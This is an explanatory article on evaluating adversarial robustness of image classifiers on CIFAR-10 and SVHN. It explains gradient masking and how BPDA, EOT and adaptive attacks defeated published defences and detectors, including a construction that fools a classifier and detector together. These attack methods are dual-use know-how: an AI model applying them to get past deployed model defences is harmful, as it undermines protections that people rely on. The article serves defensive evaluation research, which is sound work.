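# Whether adversarial robustness gains on CIFAR-10 and SVHN hold up against stronger and adaptive attacks

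## What does a robustness score on CIFAR-10 or SVHN measure?

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and since about 2013 researchers have known that a network can mislabel an image after tiny, deliberately chosen changes, which make the image an adversarial example. Many papers have since proposed defences, and they usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy depends on the network, what the attacker is allowed to do, and how good the attack is.

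Much of this work uses test images from two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* splits them into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs, with one class per digit. Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) studied this problem in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* because machines could already read handwritten digits well but were still much worse than people at reading digits in photographs. The dataset's own page, *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, lists 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and another 531,131 somewhat easier ones.

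Images in both sets are 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the classifier receives each image as a list of 3,072 numbers. The small size is a large part of the appeal, because an attack may need hundreds of passes through the network for each image. Running 1,000 attack steps on the full CIFAR-10 test set takes ten million gradient computations, and the same experiment would take far more computation at photographic resolution. One percentage point of accuracy corresponds to 100 test images on CIFAR-10 and about 260 on SVHN.

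### What the attacker may do

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why small changes can fool a network. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and a shift of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, each input contributes only about 0.0003, but the sum moves by almost 1. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why a network can withstand noise and still fail against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

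A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies the attacks the network is supposed to resist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Most attackers want any wrong label (an untargeted attack), but some want a particular one (a targeted attack). Most of the defences discussed here are claimed to withstand white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, or attacks a substitute network and hopes the attack also works on the original. Carlini and colleagues adopt the rule from cryptography that a defender may keep a small, replaceable secret, such as fresh random numbers, but should assume that the attacker knows the method.

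Capabilities come down to a distance and a limit on it. Write δ for the list of 3,072 changes. Two distances dominate:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The attacker may alter every value in the image, but none by more than the limit.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). The attacker may change a few values a lot or many values a little.

ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds permit different changes to an image. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 and an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both.

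The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attack may change an image. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255, but not every defence uses it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked six CIFAR-10 defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, of which five claimed robustness at 0.031 and one only at 0.015. With ℓ2 a reader also has to check the scale, because Athalye and colleagues normalise by the number of pixels, so their ℓ2 budget of 0.005 is not an ordinary Euclidean distance. The budget has to be small for the score to be meaningful. Carlini and colleagues note that most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2, so errors on them shouldn't count against a classifier.

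An ℓ∞ limit doesn't describe a realistic attacker very well, since someone who wants to fool a camera has no reason to respect it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the convention because it is precise enough to test and because, they argue, a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser rules.

### How the attacks work

Training a network means adjusting its weights θ so as to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is small when the network gives image x its correct label y with high confidence. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

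maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ staying a valid colour value.

The loss is a stand-in for the attacker's goal, a wrong label. The common cross-entropy loss is −log of the probability the network gives to the correct class. With ten classes, the network is certainly right if the loss is below 0.69 (probability above one half) and certainly wrong if it is above 2.30 (probability below one tenth). Between those values, the network could be right or wrong.

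The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, makes one move. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each of the 3,072 values the direction that raises the loss, and then shifts every value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

A colour value of 120 becomes 128 or 112. This is exactly the worst possible change for a two-class linear model, but it is a guess for a deep network, because the gradient describes the loss at the original image and may point in a different direction a few brightness levels away.

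Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, and it runs like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
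3. Project: pull back any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. For example, a colour value of 120 with a budget of 8 may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125, two upward steps of 2 take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient later changes sign because other values have moved, further steps can lower the value again. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step.

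*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced an attack that searches for the smallest change that yields a chosen wrong label. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the margin by which that label still trails in the network's raw scores. Other researchers often take only the margin term and optimise it with PGD within a fixed budget, so "CW" in a results table may refer to this variant.

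Mądry and colleagues ran several of these attacks on one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8 out of 255. They had made the network robust by adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated against the network as it trains.

| Attack | Test images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
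| CW margin, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row, and so is the budget. Had Mądry and colleagues stopped at FGSM, they could have reported a robust accuracy more than ten points higher. (The top row matters too: the network gets 12.7% of the images wrong before anyone attacks it, and these count against it throughout.)

### Why the score is an upper bound

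A robustness score is meant to measure the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change within the budget. An attack can't measure this share directly. When it succeeds on an image, the adversarial example proves that the network isn't robust there. When it fails, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it, and the score counts the image as robust in both cases. Measured robust accuracy is therefore equal to or higher than the true value. As Athalye and colleagues describe it, an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, but the defender has to show that there is none. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof of robustness for each image counted, and the share of images with such a proof is called certified accuracy.

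A score from a weak attack can greatly overstate robustness. Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 paper in which Shaham, Yamada and Negahban tested their defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey. The classifier must then give the same answer each time, and with ten equally common classes it will be right 10% of the time. The reported 70% therefore reflected the attack's weakness.

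A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, but it can be evidence of robustness, depending on the attack. Mądry and colleagues made a serious case that PGD's failures are informative. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods rarely land. The experiment covered only ordinary networks and their own adversarially trained ones. A defence built on some other principle could have a loss surface on which PGD makes no progress, so the conjecture needs to be tested again for each new kind of defence.

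### Three meanings of "stronger"

When a paper announces that a stronger attack has lowered a defence's score, "stronger" can mean quite different things.

A stronger attack may use more computation or a better optimiser. Going from 7 to 20 PGD steps lowered the Mądry network's accuracy by 4.2 points. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success doesn't rise. They report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a step size of 1 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite one case elsewhere that took a million. They see little point in a threat model that allows an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000.

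A stronger attack may also be an adaptive one, meaning that the attacker has studied the defence and changed the attack to suit it. An early example involves defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities output by a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the defence inflates the inputs to the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns raw scores into probabilities. This alone made a standard attack fail. After they scaled the inputs back down and made two other minor changes, the same attack produced its chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. The defence had caused gradient masking, where the network's gradients become useless to the attacker although adversarial examples still exist.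 Carlini and Wagner's new general-purpose attacks also succeeded against the defence every time. An evaluator often needs an attack that is both strong and adapted to the defence, since taking more steps along a useless gradient doesn't help.

The attacker may also have been allowed larger or different changes, such as a budget of 16/255 instead of 8/255, or a rotation of the image. The other two kinds of result tighten the estimate of one fixed quantity, while changing the budget or distance changes the quantity being measured. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues do not count an ℓ∞ attack that exceeds this limit as a break. They call such findings useful because they show that the original claim may have little practical value, but the findings do not refute it.

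### Scoring several attacks together

No single attack finds every adversarial example, so careful evaluators run several and must combine the results. Suppose a classifier gets 100 images right before any attack. Attack A breaks images 1 to 40, and attack B breaks images 31 to 60. Alone, A leaves a robust accuracy of 60% and B leaves 70%. Averaging them gives 65%, which doesn't describe any attacker. Reporting only the more damaging attack gives 60%, which is still too high because it counts images 41 to 60 as robust even though B found adversarial examples for them.

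A real attacker would try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works. Images 1 to 60 each fall to at least one attack, so the correct score is 40%. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, f(a(x)) is 1 if the classifier is still right on image x after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The score is the mean over images of the minimum of f(a(x)) over attacks. Taking the minimum over attacks of the mean over images instead gives the incorrect 60%.

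How much this matters depends on how many images both attacks break. The combined score would have stayed at 60% if B had broken only images that A also broke, and dropped to 30% if there had been no overlap. Carlini and colleagues observe that the score under the strongest single attack is often close to the combined score, and they warn against adding near-copies of PGD to an evaluation, since these tend to break the same images. The table of results for the Mądry network gives one score per attack, so we can only tell that at most 45.8% of images would have survived both PGD and the CW margin attack. Because separate scores don't show the overlap, AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that later became a standard test, scores each image by its worst result.

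## Why can a defence stop one attack and fail against the next?

FGSM and PGD both take their direction from the gradient of the loss, so a defence can stop both by corrupting the gradient, even if the network remains just as easy to fool. To compute the gradient, a forward pass takes the image through the network to the loss, and a backward pass then multiplies together the derivatives of all the layers. One layer with a derivative that is zero, wrong or random spoils the whole product, and PGD then pushes the image in a direction that has little to do with raising the loss. This is how gradient masking arises, and an attacker who finds a better direction another way can still find the adversarial examples.

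### Large logits and defensive distillation

A network with very large raw scores can mask its gradient without any unusual component. These scores, one per class, are called logits. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, the softmax gives that class the probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for an image of class y as

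∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ.

As the network becomes certain of the right answer, p_y approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0, and every term shrinks to nothing.

Suppose a model gives three classes logits of 200, 50 and 30, and the first class is correct. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the second class gets a probability of about e⁻¹⁵⁰, or 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, and the third gets even less. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0. The gradient is then zero for all 3,072 colour values. PGD moves each value by the sign of its gradient, which is also zero, so the image stays where it started.

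Dividing the logits by 100 gives 2, 0.5 and 0.3. The probabilities become 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13, and the factors in the gradient become −0.29, 0.16 and 0.13. The division also makes the gradient 100 times smaller, but this doesn't affect the attack because PGD uses only the gradient's signs. The largest logit stays the largest on every image, so the network gives the same labels as before, but the PGD code that failed earlier can now attack it.

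Croce and Hein ran this experiment on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 were ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate, and lower, robust accuracy. (They went on to design a loss that ignores the scale of the logits altogether, the DLR loss.)

Large logits are also what made defensive distillation look so strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the method, which works as follows:

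1. Train a first network, the teacher, dividing its logits by a constant T (the temperature) before the softmax.
2. Run the teacher on the training images and record its probabilities. It may give a handwritten digit an 80% chance of being a seven and a 20% chance of being a one.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these probabilities instead of the plain labels, again dividing by T.
4. Set T back to 1 when the second network is in use.

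The richer labels were meant to keep the second network from overfitting, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. But because the network has to produce confident probabilities after its logits are divided by T during training, it learns logits about T times larger than usual, and at test time the logits are no longer divided by T. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. In the original tests on handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

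Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and offered this as the explanation for the gain in robustness. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added that the defence also stopped FGSM. But a small gradient shows only that the loss is flat at the image, and a logit of 200 produces a flat loss even when the image is very close to one that the network gets wrong.

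Carlini and Wagner's attack that month, which divided the logits by T again, succeeded on 96.4% of images with distillation and 86% without it. They call the comparison not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that the defence helped. Their later, general-purpose attacks did need larger changes to the image to fool distilled networks. On CIFAR-10, with a randomly chosen target class, distillation raised the average ℓ∞ change from 0.013 to 0.023, which is still below 8/255, or 0.031.

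Vanishing gradients don't fully explain these failures. One version of the earlier attack took its gradients directly from the logits, so they didn't vanish, but it still failed because it treated all logits as equally important. A rise from −100 to −90 in a very unlikely class counted as much as a fall from 10 to 0 in the leading one, and distillation made this error worse by enlarging the logits. Dividing the logits by T also didn't make FGSM succeed, and Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain why.

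An attacker could also succeed without using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network, choosing ones that it misclassified with high confidence, and these also fooled the distilled network. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence, discusses gradient masking and the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, and proposes a variant to address the failures.

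### The nine defences of ICLR 2018

Researchers knew about gradient masking well before the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. ICLR accepted thirteen papers on defences that year, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine. They kept each paper's own threat model and ran between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps, as many as the attack needed to converge. In their conference talk, they said they had first reproduced the original claims with the original, weaker attacks, and had shown their results to the papers' authors.

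Seven of the nine turned out to rely on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. This is their term for gradient masking that follows from the way a defence is built, as opposed to masking that a network picks up during training. They broke six of the seven completely and one in part. The gradients had failed in three ways, each with its own remedy:

| Type | What goes wrong | Remedy |
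|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is missing or incorrect, often because a step of the defence is not differentiable | Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence uses fresh random numbers, so each gradient describes only one random draw | Expectation over transformation (EOT) |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A very long chain of computation makes the gradient tiny or enormous | Reparameterisation |

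The remedies are less closely tied to particular types than they appear in the table. Athalye and colleagues often combined them, and BPDA was useful against all three types.

### Shattered gradients

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to the network. The values 120 and 121 both become 128, so the rounding step has a derivative of zero there. Between 111 and 113 the output jumps from 96 to 128, and the derivative is undefined at the jump. Backpropagation therefore can't carry a useful gradient through this step.

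BPDA leaves the forward pass alone and changes only the backward pass. The attacker runs the image through the real defence, with its rounding, and then swaps the rounding step for a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. Many defences clean the image with some function g before classifying it with a network f, and the cleaned image looks much like the original. Since g(x) ≈ x, the simplest replacement for g is the identity, whose derivative is 1:

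∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ is approximately ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂).

The attacker cleans the image, computes the network's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies the resulting step to the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors are small enough for it to make progress. Athalye and colleagues used this method against JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, two of the image transformations in one of the nine papers. That paper's strongest defences had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The new attacks, which used EOT where the transformation was random, reduced the accuracy of the strongest defences to 0%.

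Keeping the real defence in the forward pass matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

#### Thermometer encoding

The best-known case of shattered gradients began with the linear explanation of adversarial examples, that networks fail because thousands of tiny shifts in the input add up in a nearly linear way. If so, a defender might feed the network something that doesn't respond linearly to those shifts. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) did this by replacing each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. With l levels and a colour value x between 0 and 1, entry k of the row is 1 if x > k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, where the ones fill the row from the left like the column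 in a thermometer.

If an attacker adds 8/255 to a pixel value of 0.66, it rises to 0.69 and its encoding doesn't change. Adding the same amount to 0.69 raises it to 0.72, which flips the seventh entry of the encoding from 0 to 1. The encoding's derivative is zero except at such jumps, so ordinary PGD gets no useful gradient through it.

Buckman and colleagues built an attack called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the encoded inputs. Against LS-PGA, an encoded network without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They then trained a network on adversarial examples from seven steps of LS-PGA and reported 79.16% accuracy. The best earlier result they cite was 50.00%, under the strongest white-box attack known at the time, so the 29-point gain would have been a large advance if it had held up.

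In one of the thermometer-encoding paper's own experiments, adversarial examples computed on a standard adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, whereas the white-box attack, LS-PGA, reduced it only to 79%. A white-box attacker can use those same images, so the true white-box accuracy could be no higher than 67%, and LS-PGA must have been missing adversarial examples.

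For their BPDA attack, Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard steps of the encoding with ramps, again on the backward pass only:

τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

For a colour value of 0.66 and ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 recovers the thermometer code. Before rounding, each of the first six entries rises with slope 1 as the colour value rises, so the backward pass has a nonzero gradient.

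The encoded network without adversarial training fell from 50% accuracy to 1% at half the budget, 0.015, and to 0% at the full 0.031, no better than an undefended network. For the network with adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues first confirmed the claimed accuracy of roughly 80% against LS-PGA, then lowered it to 30% with BPDA. Plain adversarial training, with no encoding, scored 47% in the same study, so the encoded network was 17 points worse, although it had seemed about 30 points better.

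Athalye and colleagues attribute the failure to training on examples from LS-PGA, a weak attack, which left the network unprepared for a strong one. If they are right, the encoding both misled the evaluation and weakened the examples used in training. The comparison doesn't show how a thermometer network trained on BPDA examples would have done, so it is better evidence against the claimed gain than against encodings in general.

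#### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Another of the nine papers proposed detecting adversarial examples by their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a statistic based on the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours, measured inside the network. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours, the estimate is LID = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹. Its proposers had found that LID was much larger for existing adversarial examples than for normal images. They told Athalye and colleagues that they did not mean it as a defence, but they had tried to evade it with an attack designed to lower LID while changing the label, and this attack never succeeded.

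The detector's formula is differentiable, so it gave no obvious sign of a problem. But the neighbours it uses change as the attack alters the image, and a step that helps with the current neighbours may not help with the next ones. Athalye and colleagues avoided this difficulty by ignoring the detector and generating adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. At a perturbation budget of 0.015, the detector passed 97% of these examples as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images. At 0.031, they reported an accuracy of 5%.

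### Stochastic gradients

A defence may also make random changes each time it classifies an image, such as resizing the image or switching off parts of the network. A single gradient the attacker computes reflects only one set of random changes, and the defence will use a different set next time.

The attacker should aim instead at the average behaviour of the defence. With t for a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, EOT rests on the identity

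∇ₓ E_{t∼T}[f(t(x))] = E_{t∼T}[∇ₓ f(t(x))].

Because the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, the attacker can draw several transformations, compute a gradient for each, and step in the direction of the mean gradient. For example, if the average gradient for one colour value is 0.1 and the randomness adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, a single draw has the right sign 54% of the time. The mean of 25 draws has the right sign 69% of the time, and the mean of 100 draws 84%.

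One ICLR paper defended ImageNet classifiers by randomly resizing each image and padding it with zeros in a random position. The paper reported 32.8% accuracy under an attack on a small fixed set of these patterns, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0.0%, counting an attack on an image as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

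On CIFAR-10 the random defence was stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random, keeping large values more often than small ones, and scales up those it keeps. The paper that introduced SAP tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step of their attack, fixed a numerical problem in the gradient, and reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

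That 0% was not a fair result, because the 2018 study attacked a faulty copy of SAP. Dhillon, who led the work on SAP, and Carlini, one of the attackers, corrected the error in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). SAP averages its output over many random runs, but Carlini left out this step when he rebuilt the defence. To avoid the drop in clean accuracy this would have caused, he doubled the number of values drawn in each layer, which weakened the defence. The original attack failed against a correct version. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced its chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images.

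Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of masking. Adversarial examples computed on the same network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time against the network with SAP, so the undefended network's gradients were evidently better than the defended one's. They then used BPDA, running the forward pass through SAP and the backward pass through the plain network, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%. The original conclusion about SAP was correct, but for two years the evidence for it was an attack that did not work. Dhillon and Carlini say that nobody would have found the error if the code for both papers had not been released. They also warn that BPDA uses a gradient known to be wrong, so a careless attacker will often do worse with it than without it.

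### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run an optimisation before classifying an image. PixelDefend, for example, replaces the input with a nearby image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. To differentiate through such a procedure, an attacker has to treat all its steps as one extremely deep network. Over 100 steps, a gradient that halves at each step shrinks to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size, while one that is multiplied by 1.5 at each step grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷.

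PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, against perturbations of up to 0.031. The paper dismissed attacking its image purifier and the classifier together, because the gradients would vanish and the attack would need too much computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which approximates the purifier's gradient instead of computing it, and reduced accuracy to 9%. When they put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy was no higher than with that classifier alone.

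Reparameterisation removes the long chain by having the attacker search over a new variable z instead of over images. Suppose a defence first projects the image with a procedure g and then classifies the result with f. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker can then skip g and differentiate f(h(z)), which has a short chain and a well-behaved gradient.

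Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces an input image with the closest image that a generator G can produce. The Defense-GAN paper had not claimed robustness on CIFAR-10, so they tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They searched for a generator input z that minimised ‖G(z) − x‖² plus a constant times a classification loss, so that G(z) was close to the original digit x but got the wrong label. They found such images every time, with an average ℓ2 change of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier.

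These images would defeat a Defense-GAN that always found the closest generator image. The actual program finds it only approximately, so it moved the adversarial images slightly and often undid the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, reduced accuracy to 55%. Because of its inexact search, Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke only in part.

### What was left on CIFAR-10

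The following table sets the scores at 0.031 beside those that the defences' own authors had reported.

| Defence | Original score | Score in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 79% | 30% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Single-step attacks only | 0% (0.1% after correction) |
| LID | Not proposed as a defence | 5% |
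| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training alone | 46% | 47% |

Only plain adversarial training, in the last row of the table, held up. This defence, from Mądry and colleagues, was one of two among the nine that did not rely on masking. The attacks succeeded on about half of the images, but Mądry and colleagues had already reported a similar rate. They had also tested for all the usual symptoms of masking. Two years later, Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

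The other was cascade adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples on one network and uses them to train a second. The original evaluation tested it properly, with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and reported 16% accuracy at the smaller budget of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. The reported score therefore held up, but the defence was weak, since plain adversarial training scores over 70% at that budget. A reported score is easier to believe when the defence has usable gradients, but it may still be low.

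### Five warning signs

A reader can often spot masking in a paper's own results without running a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

1. **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can correct its course after each step, so it should do at least as well as FGSM. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** An attacker who knows everything can still run any black-box attack. When the attacker seems to do better with less information, the extra information, which is mainly the gradient, must be misleading. The thermometer network's 67% and 79% are an example.
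3. **An attack with no budget fails on some images.** With no limit on the change, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, so every classifier should score 0%. The unlimited attack on LID, which never succeeded, shows this sign in its extreme form.
4. **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example, an attack that follows a useful gradient should have found one too.
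5. **A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.** Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so success cannot properly fall as the budget grows, and it should rise clearly when the budget grows a lot. A flat curve suggests that the attack is not using the extra room.

All five checks compare one attack with another to catch cases where the stronger attack underperforms. If every attack in a paper underperforms equally, the comparisons may look normal. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass.

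*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values, learns during training how much to add, and combines this with adversarial training. According to its original paper, it shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues tested it on 100 classes of ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, a network with noise in its weights scored 60.6% and the network without noise scored 50.9%, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, the noisy network scored 44.5%, about six points below the network without noise. All sixteen noisy networks they tested showed the same reversal.

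Popovic and colleagues took the checklist result from the defence's own paper and measured the effect of EOT on a different set of networks. Even so, a noisy defence could plausibly pass the checklist. A poor gradient, with the right sign only 54% of the time, is still of some use to an attack. PGD still gains from more steps and a larger budget, and it still beats FGSM, so the defence passes each comparison while its score remains several points too high. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT attacks to the checklist but say that even this may miss some cases.

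Defences continued to fail against other researchers' attacks after the 2018 study. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more, all from papers that had tried to include adaptive attacks.

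## Is it enough for authors to attack their own defence?

The people who design a defence know it best, so they should be able to design a good adaptive attack against it. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked thirteen of the newer defences themselves, they measured much lower robust accuracy than the designers had.

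### Ten detectors

Some defences add a detector that rejects images that look altered, rather than trying to label adversarial examples correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, mainly against two kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know about the detector and attacks only the classifier. The second knows exactly how the detector works and searches for an image that fools both it and the classifier.

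Several of the detectors had done well against FGSM and similarly weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, which searches for the smallest adversarial change in ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10, most of the detectors failed even when the attacker was not trying to evade them.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, or a separate detector network (two detectors) | Catches 70%, but rejects 40% of normal images | Average change grows by less than 5% |
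| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Catches 81%, but rejects 28% of normal images | Average change grows from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | No detectable difference | Not needed |
| Principal components of the inner layers | Rejects 98% of normal images | Not needed |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Misses the attack even with 10,000 images | Not needed |
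| Density of the last hidden layer | 80% of adversarial images look more normal than the originals | Not needed |
| Disagreement under dropout | Catches 95% | Average change grows about fivefold |

One of the other two reduces images to a few principal components, and Carlini and Wagner tested it only on handwritten digits. The other applies a simple blur, which didn't increase how much an informed attacker had to change an image.

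To fool a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner treated the detector as an eleventh class. Let Z_F be the classifier's logits and Z_D the detector's score, which is positive when it rejects an image. The combined network G keeps the ten logits and adds

G(x)₁₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ.

If the largest logit is 10 and the detector's score is 0.5, the eleventh entry is 15 and the image is rejected. If the detector's score is −0.2, the eleventh entry is 8 and the classifier's answer is kept. An ordinary attack that makes a chosen wrong class the largest entry of G therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

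The dropout detector runs an image through the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and rejects it if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images from the combined attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the detector's score, which comes from probabilities and can vary by several orders of magnitude, so they couldn't find a good balance between the size of the change and the rest of the loss. They then tried a simpler attack. They fixed several copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for an image that all the copies gave the same wrong label. Because the detector only rejects images when the answers vary, this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

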